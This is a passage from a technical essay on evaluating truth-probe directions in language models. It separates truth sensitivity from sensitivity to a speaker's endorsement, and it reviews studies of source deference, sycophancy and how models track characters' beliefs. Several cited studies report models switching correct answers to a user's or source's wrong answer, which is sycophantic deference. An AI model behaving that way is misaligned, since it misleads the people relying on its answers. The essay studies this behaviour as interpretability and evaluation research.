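| Candidate 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

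For Candidate 1, the true claims average $(0.95+0.90)/2 = 0.925$ and the false ones average $(0.10+0.05)/2 = 0.075$, so $T = 0.85$. An endorsement raises the score by 0.05 on both true and false claims, so $B = 0.05$. The candidate's score depends mostly on whether the claim is true and slightly on whether the speaker endorses it.

Candidate 2 is a speaker-following belief feature, meaning it tracks the beliefs of whoever is speaking. It gives 0.95 to claims the speaker accepts and 0.05 to claims the speaker rejects, so the test rules it out.

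Candidate 3 separates clear truths from clear falsehoods when the speaker is neutral, which it must do to be calibrated, but it gives 0.5 whenever the speaker has an opinion. Its score then stays the same whichever opinion the speaker holds, but it no longer distinguishes true claims from false ones. If we chose the candidate whose score changed least across speakers, we would pick Candidate 3 over Candidate 1, so the test needs T as well as B.

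In this example, an ordinary accuracy check would not distinguish the truth-like candidate from the one that follows the speaker. If the speakers were right about everything, the only groups would be endorsed truths and rejected falsehoods. The difference between those groups is always $T + B$, which here is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$ for both Candidate 1 and Candidate 2.

The opposite comparison, between rejected truths and endorsed falsehoods, gives $T - B$, which is 0.80 for Candidate 1 and −0.90 for Candidate 2. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* uses a similar comparison. It scores probes only on questions where the truthful character, Alice, and the error-prone one, Bob, give different answers, so in Bob's contexts a probe's output can match the facts or Bob's answer, but not both. This works well for separating candidates that track only truth from those that track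 only endorsement. But a candidate that mixes the two equally, with T and B both at 0.45, scores zero, as does Candidate 3. Reporting T and B separately distinguishes these two candidates.

Both scores are averages, so opposite effects can cancel out. A feature for "the speaker is right about this" would be 1 for endorsed truths and rejected falsehoods, and 0 for rejected truths and endorsed falsehoods. Its T and B would both be 0, even though its value flips when the speaker switches from endorsing a claim to rejecting it. A candidate feature could also rise when experts endorse a claim and fall when children do, leaving B near 0. Researchers should publish the four group averages and a separate B for each speaker. They should also report each speaker's average score over all the claims, because B doesn't change when a speaker lowers every score by the same amount.

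T can be misleading when the four groups differ in size. If the speakers in the example accepted 80% of the truths and 20% of the falsehoods, Candidate 2 would average 0.77 on truths and 0.23 on falsehoods, giving $T = 0.54$ even though it only follows the speaker. Averaging within each group first, then weighting the groups equally, brings T back to 0.

The choice of claims matters even more for a feature that tracks popular belief. This is a fixed-believer feature, and its B is 0 because the believer is the same whoever speaks. Suppose it gives 1 to everything most people accept and 0 to everything else. If the public is right about every claim, its T is 1. If half the falsehoods are popular misconceptions, its T falls to 0.5, and if most people also doubt half the truths, its T is 0. So researchers can use T to rule out a popular-belief feature only if the set includes claims that the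 public gets wrong.

### How many labels T needs

B requires no truth labels at all. The researcher has to know what each speaker believes, but under random assignment the prompt settles that.

T requires few labeled claims because it is only a difference between two averages. Suppose that, after averaging over speakers, a candidate's scores vary from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 0.3 among truths and the same among falsehoods. With 20 true and 20 false claims, the standard error of T is $0.3\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.09$, and the 95% interval is about ±0.19, which is narrow enough to tell 0.85 from 0. With 50 of each, the interval narrows to about ±0.12. Adding speakers does not increase the number of labeled claims, so 40 claims under 15 speakers still count as 40. In practice, covering a variety of claims will probably require more labels than the statistics do, since a set of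 40 can hold only a few misconceptions from each subject.

The labels can also be easy to get. We already know whether a statement is true when we generate it from a table of cities and countries or from arithmetic.

If the researcher had no labels, they could replace T with the CCS loss, whose confidence term would remove Candidate 3. Candidate 2 has a low loss, but the researcher could still reject it because of its high B.

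Popular belief would still pass both checks, as would any other yes/no property of the question that doesn't depend on the speaker. We also wouldn't know which end of the direction means "true". A few dozen labels solve much of this with little effort, and there is little reason to do without them when people can check the claims.

### Speakers and controls

Two speakers are enough for the worked example's arithmetic, but they differ in many ways besides opinion. If Alice always accepts a claim and Bob always rejects it, a candidate that responds to the name "Alice" gets a high B. If opinions are assigned at random, each speaker should accept and reject equally often, so a response to the name can be distinguished from a response to the opinion.

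A wider range of speakers also makes a low B more convincing, because a candidate could be unaffected by tour guides' opinions but still shift with doctors' opinions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* describes work by Lu and colleagues, who extracted directions for many character types and found that the dominant direction measured how strongly the model was in its default assistant persona. A good set of speakers would therefore include the ordinary assistant, characters close to it, such as a teacher, and characters far from it. It should also mix experts with laypeople, although an expert's opinion may be a good reason for a truth estimate to change.

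Any text before a claim can change a probe's score for that claim. Schouten and colleagues measured this by putting different premises before a hypothesis. Some premises supported or contradicted the hypothesis, some were unrelated to it, and some were strings of random characters. They divided the score change caused by an irrelevant premise by the change caused by the relevant one. For probes trained on claims without context, the ratio was often close to 1, so random characters changed the score about as much as evidence did. For probes trained with a premise present, the ratios on Llama-2-7B were mostly between 0.4 and 0.8.

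A shift that affects endorsed and rejected claims equally cancels out of B, but one that depends on the wording does not. If the endorsing prompt is longer, or repeats the claim while the rejecting prompt doesn't, B will include the effect of the extra text. Making the two prompts differ by only one word removes most of this effect, but a candidate might still respond directly to the words "true" and "false". A useful control keeps the word but removes the endorsement, for example by having the guide call some *other* statement true just before the claim. If the score rises as much as it did with the real endorsement, the candidate is responding to the word.

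Personas need controls of the same kind. Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the biographical facts with general facts of the same length, such as one about Antarctica, and in another run with facts about the other characters. On their larger model, the general facts produced more than a third of the effect of the right biography. Without a control, they would have overstated how much of the persona effect came from the character.

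The candidate also needs controls. A researcher who tries many directions and reverses those that point the wrong way will find some that look good by luck. The quirky-models paper drew random directions, chose the better sign for each, and used the results as a baseline. Tran guarded against memorization by scoring the probe on questions held out from training and comparing it with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

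Tran's results show why the held-out questions matter. The probe was trained to separate correct from incorrect first answers, then kept fixed while the user replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, its score rose when the model corrected itself, but also when the model repeated a wrong answer, so it seems to have tracked whether the model was keeping to an answer. This pattern held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B but not for four other models.

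### Choosing the layer

A candidate is a direction at a particular layer, because the same direction can behave differently a few layers later. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context changes the truth direction's angle and length, by amounts that depend on the layer. With dozens of layers to choose from, a researcher could easily find one where B is small by chance.

To avoid this, the researcher should choose the layer before computing B. The quirky-models paper proposes a rule based on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, which is 0.5 by chance. The researcher takes the earliest layer whose advantage over chance is at least 95% of the best layer's advantage. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the threshold is $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.40 = 0.88$, and the researcher uses the first layer to reach it. The paper favors early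 layers because probes from later ones transferred less predictably between characters.

That ranking should use prompts in the test's format. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text, then checked it on the same kind of statements inside a chat template. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still worked at layer 56 (AUROC 0.92) but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. They therefore read the probe at layer 56, although several of the paper's persona tables come from layer 30. A candidate at chance in the test's format can have a low B for the same reason as Candidate 3. After choosing a layer, the researcher should still plot T and B for all the layers so readers can see whether the result depends on the choice.

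### Intervals and thresholds

A confidence interval for B has to account for the choice of both speakers and claims. If B has a standard deviation of 0.10 across speakers, the 95% interval for its average is about ±0.055 with 15 speakers and about ±0.90 with two. The interval with two speakers covers almost every possible result, and adding more claims will not fix that. A practical method is to resample both the speakers and the claims many times and recompute the scores each time.

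A researcher should not count repeated training runs as extra speakers or claims. Label-free training can find different features from different random starts, as CCS did in the "Banana" experiment. Each result is then a separate candidate with its own T and B, and averaging their scores could produce a respectable pair that no actual probe has.

The test requires a small B, so the researcher should check that the upper end of its interval lies below the threshold. A B that does not differ significantly from zero is not enough, because it might only reflect a small experiment. With $B = 0.05$ and an interval of ±0.055, the upper end is 0.105, so Candidate 1 would pass a threshold of 0.15 but not one of 0.10.

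Neither score has an established threshold. A sensible minimum for T is a value that random directions and shuffled-label probes almost never reach. Requiring B to be zero is too strict, because irrelevant wording moves every probe a little and a speaker's belief can be evidence about the claim. The ratio of B to T also matters. A candidate with $T = 0.10$ and $B = 0.05$ has the same B as Candidate 1, but the speaker's opinion moves it 50% as much as the truth does, compared with about 6% for Candidate 1.

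The more candidates a researcher tests, the more unsuitable ones are likely to pass by luck. If there are 1,024 candidates and each unsuitable one has a 5% chance of passing, about 50 will pass. Every candidate that passes therefore needs a second round with new claims and new speakers.

The same applies to any method that searches for a low B directly. For example, subtracting a third of Candidate 2 from a candidate with $T = 0.6$ and $B = 0.3$ leaves T at 0.6 and reduces B to exactly 0. The subtraction may have removed the speaker's influence and left a better estimate of the truth, or it may have cancelled that influence only for the speakers in the experiment. Testing the new candidate on speakers who weren't used in the search can show which happened.

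## When a truth estimate should change with the speaker

What people say is evidence, so an estimate of whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon can depend on who says it is, even though the fact doesn't. Most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge (Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018), but they disagree about how it works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), the central question is whether testimony has authority of its own or gets it from perception, memory and inference. On either view, hearing a reliable person assert a claim can be a good reason to think it more likely, so a sound truth feature may have a high believer sensitivity, B.

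### How far a reliable speaker should move the estimate

Suppose a speaker is right 90% of the time, so that she asserts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and denies the rest. If the model gives a claim probability $p$ before she speaks, Bayes' rule gives the probability after she asserts it:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{asserts}) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

For a claim at 0.50, this is $0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90$. When she denies a claim, the 0.9 and the 0.1 swap, so a claim at 0.99 falls only to $0.099/(0.099 + 0.009) \approx 0.92$. Her assertion multiplies the odds by 9 and her denial divides them by 9, so her denial changes odds of 99 to 1 into 11 to 1.

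| Before she speaks | After she asserts it | After she denies it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 0.80 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.917 | 0.082 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.009 |

The last column shows the value of B for a perfectly calibrated truth estimate, if the candidate's score is a probability. With a threshold of 0.15, the estimate would pass on the claims in the last two rows and fail on the others. If no change were allowed, it would fail on every claim in the table.

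The calibrated score behind B isn't a probability. For a well-calibrated linear probe, the raw score is the logarithm of the odds, and her assertion adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to it however sure the model already was. If clear truths have a probability of 0.99 and clear falsehoods 0.01, their scores are 9.2 apart. Replacing her denial with her assertion raises the score by 4.4, so B is $4.4/9.2 \approx 0.48$ even on claims the model is sure of. Real activations may not move this way, but a researcher who wants to compare B with the table should convert the scores to probabilities first.

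How much the estimate should shift also depends on how the researcher introduces the speaker. An instruction to play Darwin provides no new evidence about the aether if the model already encodes what Darwin believed. A description of the audience also provides no evidence unless it includes the audience's opinion. Testimony therefore justifies a high B mainly when the prompt attributes the statement to a speaker or the listener states a view.

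### Removing the justified shift

The simplest remedy is to test with claims the model is sure of, since one speaker should barely change the probability it gives them. Researchers can look for such claims by asking the same question in several wordings and keeping those on which the model's answer never varies. But these are mostly claims that people can check too. The test would therefore miss a candidate truth feature that stays the same across speakers for capital cities but might follow the speaker's view on an open question in biology.

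A researcher can also remove the evidence by assigning opinions at random, but only if the prompt says they were assigned that way. The statement "a professor says the answer is C" gives a model no indication that C was chosen at random. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) randomized whether a source agreed with the correct label. One of its stated limitations is that this measures sensitivity to how a source is framed rather than learning about the source's reliability.

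The wording of that disclosure matters. If the prompt says that a coin toss decided what the tour guide would say, the guide may not believe the claim, so a feature that tracks the speaker's beliefs need not change. That feature would get a low B and pass. A better prompt might say that the researchers found one guide who accepts the claim and one who rejects it, then tossed a coin to decide which to quote. The quoted guide would then believe what they say, but the choice of guide would carry no information about the Wall.

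Models may ignore such a sentence. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked GPT-4 which of two sets of items was closer to a third. It preferred the set labeled B to the one labeled C in 74% of cases, although the researchers had swapped the labels evenly. In a follow-up, they told GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 that the order and labels were random, and the bias remained. These models are older, and the study tested labels rather than testimony. The paper also cites work in which telling a model that a price was random may have helped. Averaging over every combination of order and label did remove the bias, but it can't replace the disclosure here, because averaging over endorsement and rejection would erase the difference that B measures.

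The remaining option is to estimate the justified shift and subtract it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) built the pieces for this using model outputs. They asked a model for the probability of an outcome, and for the probability of some evidence if the outcome did or did not occur. From those answers they used Bayes' rule to calculate what the outcome's probability should be after the evidence, then compared it with the probability the model gave. When they asked for the probabilities directly, the typical error (root mean square) was between 0.20 and 0.45 across six models, even with nobody's opinion in the prompt. Errors of that size would make the subtraction very rough.

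A worse problem with subtraction is that it can let a belief feature pass when the claim is uncertain. In the earlier worked example, the candidate that merely followed the speaker had a B of 0.90. If the speaker is right 90% of the time and the claim starts at 0.50, the justified shift is 0.80. Subtracting it leaves 0.10, which is below a threshold of 0.15, so the belief feature passes. This happens because a truth estimate and a belief feature behave almost identically when the speaker is reliable and the listener knows nothing else about the claim.

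This suggests using unreliable speakers. If a speaker is right about half of all yes/no claims, her assertion should leave a claim's probability unchanged, whatever it was before. If she is right only 20% of the time, her assertion should lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.20, while a feature for her belief should still rise. The two candidates then move in opposite directions, which is easier to detect than a small residue after subtraction. This test requires the model to take the stated reliability into account, and some models hardly respond to it.

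### Claims whose truth depends on the speaker

Some sentences make a different claim when a different person says them. A truth feature should change its value on these sentences, and the change has nothing to do with evidence. The researcher has to rewrite them or leave them out.

| Sentence | What its truth depends on | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "I was born in England" | Who "I" is | Use "Charles Darwin was born in England" |
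| "It is summer here now" | The place and the date | Use "January is a summer month in Sydney" |
| "Liquorice tastes good" | Perhaps the speaker's own taste | Leave it out |
| "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" | Whether the speaker is talking within the story | Add "In Conan Doyle's stories" |
| "Football is played with a round ball" | The speaker's dialect | Use "Association football" |

"I" is ambiguous even when the prompt attributes the statement to someone. After "A tour guide considers the next statement true", it could refer to the guide, the user or the model. Philosophers disagree about whether a statement of taste such as "Liquorice tastes good" can be true for one speaker and false for another, but testing a probe doesn't require settling that.

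A persona can also introduce fiction. A model playing a wizard can correctly say that dragons exist within the story. A candidate feature that rises on "Dragons exist" may be tracking what is true in the story, which differs from what the wizard believes, since he could be mistaken about his own world. Adding "in the real world" to the claim makes the intended question clear.

### Do models give sources too much weight?

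Several experiments hold a claim fixed and change who makes it. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They then repeated each question with an added sentence saying that some source had chosen a particular wrong option. When a model had first answered correctly, it switched to that option 41.1% of the time if the source was a subject expert and 12.5% of the time if the source was "most people".

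They also tried an unnamed source with a stated track record. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that each model changed to the source's wrong answer.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

If errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, then under Bayes' rule a model should switch to a source's answer when the source's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. Gemma's 58.6% could then be reasonable, since it answered only 59% of the questions correctly without help and so had reason to defer to a source that is right 90% of the time. Qwen's behavior is harder to justify, because it followed the source with 20% accuracy as often as the one with 90%. GPT-5.4 also barely responded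 to the source's accuracy, and may have given the best source too little weight.

Ravikiran and Vohra caution that their results don't establish over-deference, partly because a model's first answer may have been correct by chance. They also didn't report how often a model switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence, so some of Qwen's 27% may be ordinary instability.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar experiment on four newer models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5). To make the wrong answer tempting, they used the one that another model had rated most plausible. The models adopted it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose, and credible outside sources influenced them far more than the user's belief. These results look like a response to evidence. But an unsupported claim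 had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, even though nothing in the prompts suggested that the user knew more.

Atwell and colleagues measured this extra influence by replacing a third party's first name with "I" in the prompt. On Llama 3.2 1B, the change raised the log odds of the favored outcome by 1.163 on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds by 3.2. On GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, it was equivalent to multiplying them by less than 1.1. A third-party control is useful in the speaker test too, because it doesn't require estimating anyone's reliability. If two speakers are equally well informed, the evidence they provide can't justify a difference between their effects on the truth estimate.

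How much a source changes a model's rating of a political statement depends heavily on what the statement says. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated their agreement with every statement under ten attributions, giving 192,000 ratings. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" reduced agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner was the most affected. Its agreement fell by 6.18% overall and by 24.43% on international politics, relative to ratings with no source. It rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

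Germani and Spitale interpret the pattern as anti-Chinese bias. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, thinks the Taiwan example suggests something narrower, a penalty for a source that takes an unexpected position. In a follow-up, he tested six newer and older systems on the same arguments attributed to different sources. GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.36 on average when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it came from College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument at 0.74 and 0.72, respectively. A general preference for one group would have produced the same gap on both arguments. In GPT-4o, the pairing of source and argument had only a small effect.

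Loi doesn't conclude that models should ignore sources. A conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax is speaking against its expected position, and that may be a reason to believe it. He worries that a judgment about the source gets into a score for the argument itself, which the model can assess from the text. Anyone subtracting a justified shift therefore needs more than one reliability figure per speaker, because a speaker's credibility depends on what they say. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) found the same dependence with statements that were meaningless by design. Models rated a spiritual leader much less credible when he used the vocabulary of physics, while the scientist's rating changed little.

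Contested policies and meaningless statements have no checkable answer, so these ratings are weak evidence about estimates of fact. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) used equally plausible conflicting facts, which is closer to what the speaker test needs. Some source effects also seem to be shrinking. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), older models stuck to a moral view far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgment, but the effect was much weaker in five newer models.

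Models can fail in a different way when the question is about the speaker's belief. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks the model whether the user believes it. The right answer is yes even if the claim is false. Models did better on third-person belief tasks (80.7%) than on first-person ones (54.4%). The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. On first-person beliefs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. A search in October 2026 found no rerun on that year's models.

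Here the facts interfere with the model's answer about the speaker, which is the reverse of the interference in the other studies. Perhaps the models were trying to correct the user. But if a model fails to register that the user believes a falsehood, a feature for the user's belief won't rise on that claim, and the feature's B will be too low. Researchers should therefore ask the model what the speaker believes before they interpret a low B, and should prefer a third-person speaker where they can.

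### From answers to activations

A model that changes its answer after an expert speaks may have revised its estimate of the facts, or it may have kept the estimate and deferred to the expert. If it only deferred, the truth feature would stay steady while the output changed. The estimate can also change without affecting a yes/no answer, as when it falls from 0.99 to 0.92. Asking for probabilities reveals smaller changes, but the probabilities are still outputs, and Atwell and colleagues explicitly decline to treat them as readings of an internal state.

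Shapira and colleagues changed the audience to narrow down why models defer to a user's false belief. They told the model that either the user or only a private grader would see its answer, and that only accuracy counted in both cases. The false belief shifted the answers by similar amounts under both conditions. The models had understood the instructions, since they used the same information correctly in a separate decision about points. So a wish to please whoever is reading doesn't seem to explain the deference, although a habit learned from pleasing users could persist when no user is reading.

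The team also zeroed 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported agreement with mistaken users in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models then deferred less to users and performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers selected weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Deference and useful updating evidently depend on some of the same weights, so training a model to ignore speakers could also make it worse at learning from them.

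That machinery could change the truth estimate, or it could act later, between the estimate and the answer. A researcher could test this by applying the same truth probe before and after removing the weights, with and without the expert's claim. If the claim changes the probe's score only when the weights are intact, the weights probably help change the estimate. If the claim never changes the score, the deference probably happens downstream of whatever the probe measures.

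## Evidence that belief features follow the believer

The speaker test removes a belief feature only if the feature's value changes when the believer changes. This requires the model to represent what particular people in a text believe, and to use the same feature for all of them. Suppose a model had a separate direction for each person's beliefs, and a researcher tested Alice's direction with 15 speakers, one of them Alice. If the direction's believer sensitivity, B, was 0.9 for Alice and 0 for everyone else, the average would be 0.06, and the direction would pass the test even though it is a pure belief feature.

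Since 2023, several teams have found that language models' activations represent characters' beliefs, though most weren't trying to choose a truth feature. Many of the models they studied are now old, and few of the experiments change the believer while keeping the claim fixed.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment with Alice's random opinions of film reviews on the models Chinchilla (2022), T5-11B (2020) and T5-FLAN-XXL. Besides CCS, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

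On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment poorly. The activations still contained the sentiment, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. A plot showed two large groups, one for each opinion, each split again by sentiment.

A single mention of Alice's opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. The prompt also included the claim that everyone agrees with her and always copies her answers. This makes her opinion a good guide to the next answer, and may have made it more prominent than an ordinary person's opinion.

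In another experiment, the task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about. The prompt described Alice's habits but not her opinion of the text to be classified. It began with three examples, in which Alice answered correctly about an album but wrongly about two companies, along with the explanation that she avoids the word "company" because she dislikes capitalism. A new text followed, which was about a company in half of the cases.

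On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answer on the company texts while classifying the other texts well. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the methods were accurate on both kinds of text, so the effect depended on both the method and the model.

The wording of this prompt makes the result harder to interpret. Its last line has the form "Alice says 'Choice 2'", which is true if Alice would say "Choice 2", even when Choice 2 is the wrong topic. A probe that gives her answer could therefore be tracking either her belief or the truth of the line. The film prompt mostly avoids this problem because it ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", although these sentences are still about what the speaker thinks.

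### Belief or matching words?

Farquhar and colleagues point out another explanation for the film result. Alice's opinion contains the word "positive" or "negative", and so does the answer at the end of the prompt. A feature that detects whether the two words match would reproduce her opinion perfectly without representing Alice. Theorem 1 allows this feature, among many others.

Changing the speaker could separate these explanations if every prompt contained both opinions:

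> Alice thinks the review is positive. Bob thinks the review is negative. The next sentence is Alice's. The review is positive.

The researcher then changes "Alice's" to "Bob's" and nothing else. The opinion words and their order stay the same, so a feature that only compares words should keep its value. A feature for the current speaker's belief should fall, because Bob thinks the review is negative. Repeating the test with the two opinions swapped would show whether the feature was responding to the names.

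A feature could still pass by matching the last word to the speaker's opinion, though it would have to connect each opinion to the person who holds it, which is most of what a speaker-following belief feature does. A further check is to use the sentence "Alice doubts that the review is positive", where the words match but Alice believes the opposite.

The company experiment is less open to the word-matching explanation because Alice hasn't yet given an opinion on the new text. But the probe might have learned to reverse the answer whenever the text is about a company, whoever is answering. Adding Bob, who answers correctly about companies, would have tested this by showing whether the probe's answer changed with the speaker. Both experiments changed what Alice thought but never replaced her with another speaker, so they can't show whether the feature would track Bob's beliefs when he answers.

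### Noor and the oat milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories in which a character may miss an important event. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. A statement about what the pitcher contains follows the story.

Each statement has an "oracle" label, which records whether the statement is true in the story, and a "protagonist" label, which records whether Noor believes it.

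| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | False |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | True |

These are the four groups the speaker test needs. Noor accepts a true statement in one version of the story and rejects it in the other, and the versions differ only in whether she sees the swap. A feature for the facts of the story would have a truth separation, T, of 1 and a B of 0, and a feature for Noor's belief would have the reverse.

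The team ran these texts through Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023, and recorded the output of its attention heads at the last token. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The team trained a separate linear probe on each head's output for each label.

Many heads predicted the oracle label well in all but the first few layers. Most heads did no better than chance on the protagonist label, but a small group in the middle layers reached more than 80% accuracy on held-out examples. With so many heads to choose from, luck probably inflated the best scores somewhat, but it wouldn't explain why the good heads were close together.

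This is better evidence for a speaker-following feature than the Alice experiments because the stories have different protagonists. A probe that works across them must respond to something the protagonists have in common, not just to the name "Noor". Zhu and colleagues also found that the words that most affected the heads' belief signal were those for the character's goal and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character saw it. A reader would use the same details to work out the character's belief.

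But each story has only one protagonist, so the probe might track what anyone would believe if they had missed the event. An easy check would use the coworker, who knows that the pitcher contains almond milk even in the version where Noor doesn't. If the prompt attributed the statement first to Noor and then to the coworker, a feature that follows the speaker should change between the two.

### Does the model use these heads?

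A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues changed the activations of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what the characters believed. They pushed the activations in several directions: a random one, towards "the protagonist believes this", away from "this is true", and towards "the protagonist believes this but it is false". They also repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the character's belief was true and when it was false, and the percentage of stories where the model got both versions right.

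| Change to the heads | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "believes this but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

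Unmodified Mistral usually answered with the facts even when the character didn't know them, although some of its attention heads represented the character's belief. Changing these heads along the combined direction doubled the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs, while random changes had almost no effect. So these heads can affect how the model answers questions about beliefs.

The DeepSeek result is weaker. The combined direction raised accuracy on false beliefs by 27 points but lowered it on true beliefs by 10, and the percentage of stories where the model got both versions right barely changed. A direction that just made the model answer as if every character had missed the event could produce the same pattern.

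The direction for the protagonist's belief had little effect on either model when used alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this was because the signal for the facts was too strong. The weak effect matters little for the speaker test, which only reads features, but it leaves open how much either model relies on the belief direction that the probe found.

### How a model looks up a character's belief

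In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model gets from a character's name to that character's belief. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from 2024, and found similar results in two other models. Their stories have two characters, who each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

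The process has five steps:

1. The model marks the order in which things appear. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink. The paper calls these markers ordering IDs.
2. The activations at the word "coffee" receive copies of the markers for Carla and the cup, and store them alongside coffee's own marker. This binds the character, the object and the drink together.
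3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their markers move to the last token of the prompt.
4. Attention heads compare these copies with the ones stored at each drink. They find a match at "coffee" and bring back its marker, "second drink".
5. The model uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee", which becomes its answer.

The paper calls steps 4 and 5 lookbacks because the model uses a marker at the end of the text to retrieve information from earlier in the text.

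To test this account, the researchers copied activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the first drink in the original story is beer, the second is coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". Another story has different drinks, and its correct answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activations contained the answer itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. The copied activations must have carried something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

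Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't show what happens when it gets a belief wrong.

The stories can also state that one character sees what the other does. If Carla can see Bob, she should know that the bottle contains beer, and the model's answer should change from "unknown" to "beer". Prakash and colleagues found that the model makes another marker for the sentence about who can see whom. Later tokens use this marker to retrieve information about the character being watched. That information appears to be the watched character's ordering ID, though the evidence is preliminary.

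This mechanism gives a good reason to expect belief features to follow the believer. The markers record who came first or second, so the same process works for any character without a separate direction for each. In the speaker test, a model might bind "considers the next statement true" to the tour guide in the same way. It is less clear that the mechanism would retrieve beliefs the model learned in training, because the stories state everything the model needs. The model may use a different mechanism for Darwin's belief in the aether. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found a direction for what a past era believed, which would be a good candidate to test.

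The mechanism also suggests two ways the speaker test could miss a belief feature. First, it may read the activations too early. In these stories, the model retrieves Carla's belief after the question mentions her, but the speaker test reads the activations at the end of the claim, before any question. A feature for the speaker's belief could have a low B there because the model hasn't retrieved the belief yet. This doesn't always happen, since Mistral's heads carried Noor's belief without any question. To guard against it, a researcher can add the same question about the speaker's belief after every claim and measure B again at the end.

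The other is reading the wrong layer. Between layers 34 and 52, the last token carries a marker such as "first drink", which stands for beer in one story and tea in another. A linear probe works only if one direction means "the speaker believes this" in every prompt, so it may find nothing useful in those layers. A low B in a middle layer should therefore count for less if the same candidate has a high B in a later layer.

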